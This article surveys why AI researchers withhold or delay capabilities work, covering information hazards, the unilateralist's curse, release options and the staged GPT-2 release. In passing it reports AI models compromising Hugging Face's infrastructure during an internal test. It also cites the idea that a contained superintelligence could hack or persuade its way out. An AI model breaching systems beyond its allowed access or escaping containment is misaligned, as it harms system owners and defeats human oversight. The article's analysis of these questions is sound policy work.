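# When AI researchers choose not to pursue or publish capabilities work, and why

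## What does it mean for an AI researcher to hold back?

AI researchers sometimes hold back by choosing not to pursue, publish or release work. This draws most attention when it concerns capabilities work, which is research whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more rather than safer or better understood. A researcher may hold such work back to prevent harm, or an employer may do so to protect its business, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

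Holding back stands out in machine learning because researchers routinely post their papers online for anyone to read, and many post their code as well. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI, a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day), announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The same model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI had already shared that proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company did not publish most of the results until 6 October. According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, they came with computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power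 used. OpenAI kept the model internal and said it was working to release it responsibly, so outsiders could check the theorems without being able to run the system that had found them.

The mathematicians whom OpenAI was consulting had already objected to this way of working. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

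### What there is to share

A piece of AI research has several parts, and a researcher can share some and keep others.

| What the researcher shares | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The idea | Learn that something may be possible, and try to get there independently |
| The detailed method | Rebuild the system, given skill, data and computing power |
| The code | Skip most of the programming, but still pay for data and training |
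| The training data | Train a similar model, or look for flaws in the original |
| The trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Run and modify the model without training it |
| Access to a running system | Use the model on the developer's terms |

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, set out a finer scale of eight grades, from an idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program), a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. The fewer details researchers share, the more expertise an outsider needs. Even leaving out the hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, makes code much less useful. Hagendorff ranks source code above the trained model. That order suits the small systems of 2019 better than today's large ones, for which training is the step outsiders can least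 afford.

Developers of large models mostly argue about the last two rows of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained model, though such developers usually keep the training code and data private. Anthropic's Claude 4, by contrast, runs on computers that the company controls, and outside programs send it requests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether, but cannot do this with copies on other people's machines. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, programmatic and downloadable to fully open.

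In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) add timing (when work is released) and distribution (who gets it) to the decision about what to release. OpenAI's mathematical release involved all three, since OpenAI released the proofs but not the model, did so two weeks after the announcement, and made them available to everybody.

### Why sharing became the default

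In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning*, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, publicly announced their resignations. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. When the journal began, papers were hard to distribute, and a commercial publisher helped to spread them. The internet had since removed that need, yet the journal charged institutions $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and individuals $120, and passed none of the revenue to authors. The editors supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which was free to read and let authors keep their copyright and post their own copies.

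The field defended the arrangement again in 2018, when Springer Nature planned a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to a *Science* report excerpted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018), about 3,000 people had pledged by mid-May not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. The signatories objected to journals that charge either authors or readers. Thomas Dietterich, who had also signed the 2001 letter, said the purpose was "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with little money. In the petition, quoted in *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (Retraction Watch, 2018), the signatories called the new journal's adoption as an outlet of record "a retrograde step".

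These campaigns were about cost and reach. The editors of 2001 did not discuss whether a paper might do damage, and had little reason to. By the late 2010s, some computer scientists were discussing it. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University said that his field had treated openness as "a fundamental good" and that recent events had led him and his colleagues to question it. He still wanted researchers to publish harmful findings, along with a discussion of remedies. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought that in rare cases researchers should not publish at all. Scharre gave the example of a finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

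AI researchers have never been as open in practice as in principle. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers always publish a system that others can run, and that many leave out models, data or code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Missing code is therefore weak evidence that the researchers were worried about harm.

### Six points at which researchers hold back

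Researchers can hold back before the work begins. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk at the outset, as ethics boards do in biomedicine, and not pursuing the directions that look dangerous. They admit that this is hard in AI, where much research is dual-use, meaning it builds general abilities that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A provisional example of not starting is from August 2026, when OpenAI kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.

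OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. OpenAI models had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, added that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that smaller training exercises continued, so the company slowed this work but did not abandon it.

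A researcher can decline to publish finished work. Clear examples are scarce because an unpublished result leaves no paper to find. The closest cases are those in which researchers withheld part of a known project. The group behind Face2Face, a system for manipulating faces in video, described it in papers but did not release its code. Hagendorff reports this without giving a reason.

Partial publication is easier to document, because researchers usually say in the paper that they left something out. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that beats professionals at six-player poker, but released only the pseudocode because they judged that releasing the code carried more risk than benefit. They wanted to avoid harming poker players and online poker companies. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports measurements of how public posts can influence the sources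 that AI search tools cite, but omits the templates and tools that would make manipulation easier. Its authors reasoned that sellers already offer the know-how to would-be manipulators, so publishing the measurements would help defenders more.

Delaying publication gives people time to prepare a defence. Computer-security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker and wait for a fix before telling the public. The standard example in AI is staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps, usually starting with smaller versions, and watches for harm between steps. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019.

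Developers can also finish a model but restrict access to it. In *AI面临失控？*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, 杨 wrote that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a limited release because of its advanced cyber abilities, and that Anthropic, for similar reasons, had not yet opened its Mythos model to the public.

A team that seriously considers a paper's possible harms and then publishes it in full has been careful but has not held back. One of the paths Hagendorff describes for a paper includes a pre-publication review, in which reviewers discuss possible harms. They may decide on no publication, staged publication, distribution to selected people or full publication.

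### Four things that resemble restraint

Researchers may withhold work because they fear misuse, but firms also do so to protect trade secrets, and outsiders usually have only the firm's word for its reason. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a case from November 2026 in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated for Anthropic how far AI assistance had sped up the company's progress. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence, supposedly because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. That reason appears commercial, but it could also be a safety reason for anyone who thinks such techniques would be dangerous if widely available, and the redaction looks the same either way. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances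 to themselves. Hagendorff adds that withholding a result, or showing it only to chosen journalists, can be a marketing strategy.

A scientist who keeps quiet about classified research, or who does not send software abroad because of export controls, is obeying a government rule rather than choosing to hold back, whatever they think of the danger. Hagendorff doubts that such rules work well for software, which people can copy at almost no cost and pass on with few traces. Reporting requirements can also push research into secrecy, and export controls can create black markets.

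Developers also leave some experimental models unreleased because they never meant to release them or because the models turned out not to be good enough. Amazon built experimental software to score job applicants and shut the project down after finding that it discriminated against women. The software had learned from ten years of applications that came mostly from men, and it failed at the task it was built for. OpenAI's mathematical model is harder to classify. The company described it as internal and said it was working out how to deploy such abilities widely, so the delay may reflect caution, unfinished engineering or both.

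Failed experiments make up the last group. Researchers seldom write them up because few journals or readers want them. AGMAI ran into this problem with the mathematical results and asked companies to state how many problems of comparable difficulty their models had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI published statistics on its attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Without the number of problems attempted, readers of the papers could not have known how often the model fails.

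### Forbidden knowledge

Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, wrote the fullest early account of what machine-learning researchers might have to keep to themselves. He borrowed the term "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge considered too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. People may forbid knowledge because of its nature, as religions have done; because of how researchers would have to obtain it, as with unethical experiments on humans; or because of what would happen if it became public. Hagendorff deals only with the last case, which is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

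On this account, whether a finding is forbidden depends on the political and cultural climate, so the same result may be harmless in one decade and dangerous in the next. Hagendorff therefore proposes questions instead of a list of banned topics: how large the possible harm is, how soon it could come, how easily someone could get hold of the knowledge, how much skill they would need, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. The answers change as tools improve, because ready-made software lets people with little training do what once took an expert. They also differ between projects that look alike. John Leuner, who replicated a study that inferred people's sexual orientation from photographs, published his findings but did not disclose where his data came from.

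Hagendorff also responds to the most common objection, that if one group holds back, another will do the work anyway. He argues that moral behavior is contagious, so one group's restraint can lead others to do the same, and that it is only likely to some degree, never certain, that another group will make the discovery. The second argument is sound but limited. The first relies on studies of things like the spread of solar panels and sustainable diets, which are very different from competition between laboratories.

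He is less settled on how early restraint should begin. In his conclusion, he asks for limits on how researchers share insights, not on which legitimate questions they pursue. Earlier in the paper, though, he argues that some knowledge may have no "patch" to wait for, and that researchers therefore have a duty not to conduct or publish work in certain areas.

### The cases nobody sees

Hagendorff warns that forbidden knowledge is hard to study because little can be known about what is not public. He searched scholarly databases and Google News, so he could find only cases of restraint that someone had written about.

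Any collection of known cases overrepresents developers who announce their decisions, especially large companies whose announcements become news. It also favours reasons that make the developer look good, since a company has more to gain from saying that a model is too dangerous than from saying that it wants to keep a lead. Late decisions are overrepresented too, because a staged release is public and missing code is usually noted in the paper, while a student who drops a topic after talking to a supervisor leaves no record. The known cases can show that restraint happens, how people explain it, and the minimum number of times it has happened. They cannot give a rate, because nobody has counted how often researchers could have held back.

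*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, four levels of disclosure meant to cover both information hazards and commercial confidentiality. At one level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who can try to replicate the study. At another, they immediately register the restriction and the reason for it, then release the material once the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists. If laboratories adopted this, others could count the restrictions and compare the stated reasons, but the register would still omit studies that nobody began.

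## What reasons are given for holding back, and when do they hold?

Outsiders can seldom check why a researcher or company really withheld something, but they can often check whether the stated reason makes sense. Each reason depends on factual claims that are true only in some cases, such as the claim that attackers could not have worked out the method themselves.

### Preventing harm

The argument from misuse holds only if somebody wants to do harm, the publication would give them something they lack, they are able to use it, and the extra harm would outweigh the benefits to defenders and everyone else.

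Knowing what kind of information hazard a publication creates helps test the second premise. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of a fission bomb, for example, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts are the most dangerous. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, added the product hazard, which is finished software that people with almost no skill can use to do harm.

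A precaution against one hazard can make another worse. A developer that withholds a model's weights reduces the data hazard, but if it also announces that the model is too dangerous to release, it draws attention to the idea. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that the weapons were useful and developed its own, and American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. Even citing a published paper can draw attention to it, so *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* leaves the citations out of one passage. But silence can also delay defences. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that phone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public is worried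 about cloned voices.

Some researchers worry less about who uses a result than about how fast the field is moving. They assume that publishing speeds up capabilities work more than safety research, and that people would use the time gained by holding back to prepare. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom found this plausible, partly because safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway. But he expected openness to have only a modest effect on overall speed, and gave more weight to its effect on competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they end up close together, and a leader that took six more months to finish a method of control would lose its lead.

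There are also reasons not to delay. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who expect advanced AI to save lives, and who give priority to people alive today, have a reason to want it sooner. Bostrom also acknowledged that withholding work achieves little when AI is still far from dangerous, because the work will spread before AI becomes dangerous anyway. That exception applies to much less of the field now that OpenAI has paused training because of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

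The argument from loss of control assumes that a system might act against its makers' intentions, even if no user means harm, and that its makers might be unable to stop it. Bostrom suggested in 2011 that a superintelligent program restricted to exchanging text with human gatekeepers could still hack or talk its way out. If the premises hold, they are a reason not to build the system, or not to run it until its makers can contain it. They give little reason to keep it secret while using it in-house. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure did so during an internal test, so not releasing them would not have prevented this.

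A researcher may also object to an application on moral grounds, believing that it is wrong and that contributing to it would make them partly responsible. This objection holds even if someone else would do the work, because it concerns the researcher's own part in it. Bostrom gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought he had been right to join the atomic bomb project for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but wrong not to reconsider once that danger had passed. A moral objection is easier to sustain against a particular contract than against a general method, which may have both good and harmful uses. Ovadya and Whittlestone observe, for example, that a system able to hold a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them on a large scale.

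### Protecting a career or a business

Researchers sometimes avoid a topic because of what colleagues would think of them. Bostrom calls this a signaling hazard. His example is a subject that attracts cranks, which serious academics then avoid for fear of looking like cranks themselves. The fear may be justified, and avoiding the topic may be sensible for the individual, but it does not necessarily benefit anyone else. An important question may go unstudied because the most capable researchers stayed away.

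In AI, reputation usually gives researchers a reason to publish rather than hold back, because publications show employers what they can do. Bostrom expected this to matter most to the most capable young researchers. A company that forbids publication therefore has a harder time hiring them.

The commercial argument holds only if a result gives the company a lead, rivals would copy the result, and the lead is worth more than the recruits, goodwill and outside improvements that openness would bring. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter have added that secrecy can benefit the public too, because firms invest in research expecting to profit from it, and forcing them to share everything might slow progress. Bostrom found the economic evidence inconclusive. Even without secrecy, an inventor has a head start because copying takes time, and a firm can give software away and sell the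 support.

Commercial secrecy and restraint for safety look alike from outside, but they should lead to different behavior. A company worried about misuse has reason to share the work with vetted defenders and to publish its safety techniques, even if rivals benefit. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. A company that also withholds its safety techniques from rivals needs a reason other than the risk of misuse.

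### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

The misuse argument's last premise is the hardest to judge, since the same paper can help both attackers and defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) broke this premise into smaller questions. They considered only security, and warned that the other benefits of publication may outweigh a loss of security.

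The first consideration is whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it were not published, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. The second is whether they can use it, which depends on whether they will read and understand it, whether it contains everything they need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, into a better attack.

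Together, these questions identify the attackers who gain most from a publication: those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", since highly skilled attackers do not need the publication and unskilled ones cannot use it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight is most useful to very capable groups that had just missed it, code is most useful to less capable groups, and trained weights are most useful to groups that cannot afford the training.

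On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the defenders already knew about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good fix exists, and how quickly it would reach everyone who needs it. A flaw in a computer program and a generator of persuasive text come out very differently:

| Question | Flaw in widely used software | Persuasive text generator |
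|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery | Some governments might, but most fraudsters and small groups would not |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if someone supplies the attack code | With difficulty from a paper, easily from a finished tool |
| Can defenders find a fix? | Usually, within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw | Only in part, because the weakness is people's trust in fluent writing |
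| How fast does the fix spread? | Within days through automatic updates, or at once on a website | Slowly, because many people and institutions must change their habits |

Publishing the software flaw after warning the maker tends to help defenders, because attackers might have found it anyway and the patch closes it for good. Publishing the text generator gives many attackers a new tool, and defenders cannot fix the resulting problem with a patch. Telling readers to be more suspicious is a poor remedy, since they may also come to distrust true reports.

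Automatic detection is the usual answer to this. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to detect such text. They found that after a detector had filtered Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Detection can also be impractical. Criminals once imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, and catching that automatically would require monitoring private calls and tolerating false alarms.

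Locks, like computer code, can have flaws that are easy to exploit. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace every lock in the system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a cheap fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, and more often than in computer security. They offered reasoning and examples but did not measure how often this happens. The effect of publishing also changes over time. Anyone can now get fluent, persuasive text from a public chatbot, so one more ordinary text generator gives attackers little. The analysis still applies to a system that is much more persuasive than the public ones. It gives a different result for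 AI that finds software flaws, because defenders who get the AI first can patch the flaws it finds.

Researchers have been advised to judge a line of work rather than a single paper. For example, critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 objected that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later models, including Grover, began to remove that limitation.

### The unilateralist's curse

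Even teams that weigh these questions honestly may reach different answers. Suppose ten teams make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each team independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one team publishes is therefore about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* teams wrongly decides to go ahead with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In their model, each team estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single team wrongly acts about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four teams does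 so is about half. This can happen even if no team is selfish or biased, because it takes only one team overestimating the value enough to act.

The number of teams matters a great deal, and so does their reliability:

| Teams | All hold back, if each does so with probability 0.9 | All hold back, if each does so with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
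| 20 | 12% | 82% |

Coordination helps even more. If the ten teams agreed to follow a majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake before anyone published, which at these odds happens about once in 7,000 times. Letting one team decide for all would reduce the risk to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, though they do not expect anyone to adopt that rule. Teams that cannot talk to each other can imagine how a vote would go, or require a larger expected benefit before acting.

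All these figures assume that the teams err independently. Real teams read the same papers and share many assumptions, so if each still holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten hold back is between 35% and 90%. Shared assumptions also make a vote less useful, because most of the teams may be wrong for the same reason.

An obvious objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most of the others who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that a vote including the affected public might have supported Ellsberg. They concede that the curse may have done more good than harm in the past, by offsetting too much deference to authority. The forum post *The Unilateralist's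 "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and asks people who want restraint to argue from specific harms instead of a general rule against acting alone. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

That objection is strongest when a mistake can be caught later. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects and should pass it on because years of testing will follow. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI would involve all three. The form of release also matters, because a team that mistakenly releases open weights cannot undo the release.

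### The case for publishing anyway

The same arithmetic helps to test the objection that others will do the work anyway. If nine other teams each hold back with probability 0.9, there is about a 39% chance that none of them publishes, in which case the tenth team's decision determines whether the work is published. With 49 other teams, that chance is below 1%. The objection is therefore strong when many teams could do the work and much weaker when only a few could. Even when others publish later, the delay helps if defenders use it, and how much it helps depends on how long replication takes.

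Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this consideration out. They ask researchers to make the decision they would want the whole field to make, because if every team publishes on the grounds that others will, the prediction makes itself true. The argument is a good one for a conference or a group of companies to follow, since they can set a common rule. A lone team with no influence over its rivals has less reason to accept it, because holding back may lose the team credit without preventing anything.

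A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot check hidden work. Bostrom suggested in 2017 that developers deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback on safety, so outside critics may be especially valuable on safety questions. In a case from biology, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. According to Lewis and colleagues, other laboratories that later received the bacteria contradicted both the claimed difference in sequence and the claim about antitoxins. Limiting access had meant that fewer people could discover this.

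Even in research on attacks, it is hard to tell why material is missing. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that hack. In 57% of them, researchers acknowledged that others might misuse the work, but they reported a countermeasure in only 15%. In 43%, they released no code and did not cite security as the reason, so readers cannot count those omissions as restraint.

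*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that an exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity". To let a few outsiders see what the public cannot, it proposes a committee for each restriction, made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. The members would be named in the publication and would sign a public log. The proposal has a gap where commercial interests matter most, because a company's own safety team can take the outside expert's place when the expertise is proprietary. Stronger claims would still need a named external reviewer.

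Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only a few companies can study and run the most capable systems, they decide how everyone else may use them. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for openness in 2015, when he said the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom's earlier paper also cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status from that access and so have an interest in preserving secrecy.

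Two replies weaken this objection but do not defeat it. First, open algorithms may not spread power as widely as Musk hoped, because once everyone has them, computing power decides who leads, and Bostrom expected that to favour those who are already rich and powerful. Second, if attack is easier than defence, giving everyone the same tool does not make everyone safe. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says AI systems that do research could spread dangerous knowledge irreversibly, but grants that wide access may also speed up the search for countermeasures. It favours structured access, in which people can use a system under conditions without receiving a copy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions, and opposes restricting whole fields, since that would also hold back medicine and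 defensive research. Someone must still decide who gets structured access, so it answers the worry about power only if whoever decides is accountable to people outside the company.

The remaining objection is that the harms are guesses. This is often true, partly because of secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who test whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons risk breaking national security laws or treaties, and that much of the relevant data is classified. They often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how well the results apply to dangerous ones.

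Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty should usually make researchers more careful, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. This is convincing for a virus that could evade vaccines but much less so when the worst outcome is modest, and the botulinum case shows that excessive caution can also do damage. A lack of misuse so far is not much reassurance either. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a technique becomes easier to misuse as tools improve and nobody can reverse the process. After three years, nobody had turned Face2Face into an easy-to-use product, but this showed only that misuse was still difficult. Despite his interest in information hazards, Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response was to ignore them, because society already invests too little in producing and sharing knowledge.

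### Between full release and secrecy

Most of these objections are strongest against keeping everything secret permanently, and researchers have many other choices. Ovadya and Whittlestone list options for what to release, when and to whom. Besides immediate publication to everyone, the list includes the following options for timing and distribution, each of which helps only under certain conditions.

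| Practice | How it works | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Timed release | Researchers set a publication date in advance | Defenders can be ready by then |
| Periodic evaluation | They withhold the work and reconsider at intervals, such as every two months | Somebody is tracking the defences |
| Evented release | They wait for an event, such as another team publishing the same technique | The event removes most of the reason for waiting |
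| Staged release | They publish increasingly powerful versions | Problems with weak versions give warning of problems with strong ones |
| Access on request | They approve applicants one by one, sometimes with conditions | They can recognise a dangerous applicant |
| Safety levels | An auditor approves people or organisations for all material at a given level | Approved users keep the material secure |
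| Access communities | Research groups share material within a circle they trust | The circle includes critics as well as friends |

Researchers can publish their findings and still withhold some details. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study of malware that spreads with the help of AI, leaves out some operational details. The team informed the Canadian government and promised to release its test environment and describe how it had contained the worm. Its university is setting up a process for qualified researchers to apply for access for defensive work. The team has tried to keep the attack from people in the Goldilocks zone while warning defenders and giving them a way to test their systems. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* takes a similar approach to manipulating AI search. Its researchers may release aggregate measurements after a review, so that others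 can check the findings without receiving a working method.

A developer can also build limits into the system. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to speak particular phrases, which made it harder to clone someone's voice from a recording without their consent. Watermarks can show that a video is synthetic. Ovadya and Whittlestone do not consider any of these measures reliable on its own.

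Whichever release option is chosen, reviewing one paper at a time can miss dangers that arise across several papers. Two harmless pieces of research can be dangerous in combination, and a field can reach a dangerous capability through many small steps, none of which looks worth stopping. Checking people who apply for access is also difficult. Ovadya and Whittlestone found that in 2019, researchers who received requests for their models often decided whom to trust by googling the applicant's name.

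## What happened when developers delayed or restricted their models?

In 2019 OpenAI tried two of these options, staged release and access for chosen partners, on its text generator GPT-2. In 2026 Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits flaws in software. Both companies said they were worried about misuse. Independent evidence of danger is weak for GPT-2 and fairly strong for Mythos. No one can show how much harm the delay prevented in either case.

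### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue almost any opening passage, sometimes coherently for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit. It also repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water.

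OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the large model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It supported these predictions with samples of the model's writing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

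OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, to give the field time to discuss what to do. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

The plan to release the model in stages came in May, when OpenAI began to publish larger versions one at a time and to share the two largest with selected partners. It eventually published four sizes. (Early accounts give slightly lower parameter counts for the first three.)

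| Release in 2019 | Parameters | The situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI had just announced the full model |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI believed that many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers had already released larger models |

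According to its 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI waited so that it had time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Between releases, it monitored how people used the available versions, tracked who else was close to building the same thing, and asked experts about uses it could not observe. Four partner institutions also studied the models. Cornell tested whether people believed the models' text, the Middlebury Institute examined what extremists could do with the models, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

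Some of the results were worrying. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in Cornell's study had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a narrow set of texts) to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

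Other results made OpenAI more willing to continue. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI reasoned that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one people already had. Staged release is useful because it lets a developer compare versions and judge what the next one would add. But the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with a version OpenAI had already released.

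### The students who copied it

In August 2019, about three months before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of it. According to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*, neither student had worked on language modeling before. The students adapted the code of the fake-news generator Grover and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated it. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

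They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that they had shown it was not. They thought publishing the weights would help defenders, because many others could also replicate the model and because language models were the best tools for detecting text written by language models. They had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success.

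OpenAI had withheld the finished model but published much of the method, including the rule for choosing web pages. This slowed people who lacked skill or money, but not a small team of students with a donor. After August, anyone could download a model like the largest GPT-2, so OpenAI's remaining delay could hardly have kept one from a determined spammer. But the public did not have the capability during the six months before that, and the students' success does not show that this earlier delay was worthless.

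The students also published OpenWebText, their substitute for the withheld data. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the dataset attracted new interest after the delay had ended, when chatbots became popular.

For a while, other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of Grover, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, explicitly matching the sizes already public. These decisions support Hagendorff's claim that restraint is contagious better than his own examples of solar panels and diets do. They are also part of a real case of the unilateralist's curse, because several groups had the model and withheld it until one team that disagreed published it.

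### Why the lack of misuse proves little

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). At the time, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for using it that way and no actual cases. OpenAI added that it could not know about every threat, and that motivated people could replicate such models without its help.

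It is unclear whether staging GPT-2's release worked, because OpenAI would have seen the same thing if the model had never been useful to criminals. OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely once generated text was more reliable and coherent. There was no comparison group, such as a similar model released all at once, to separate the two explanations.

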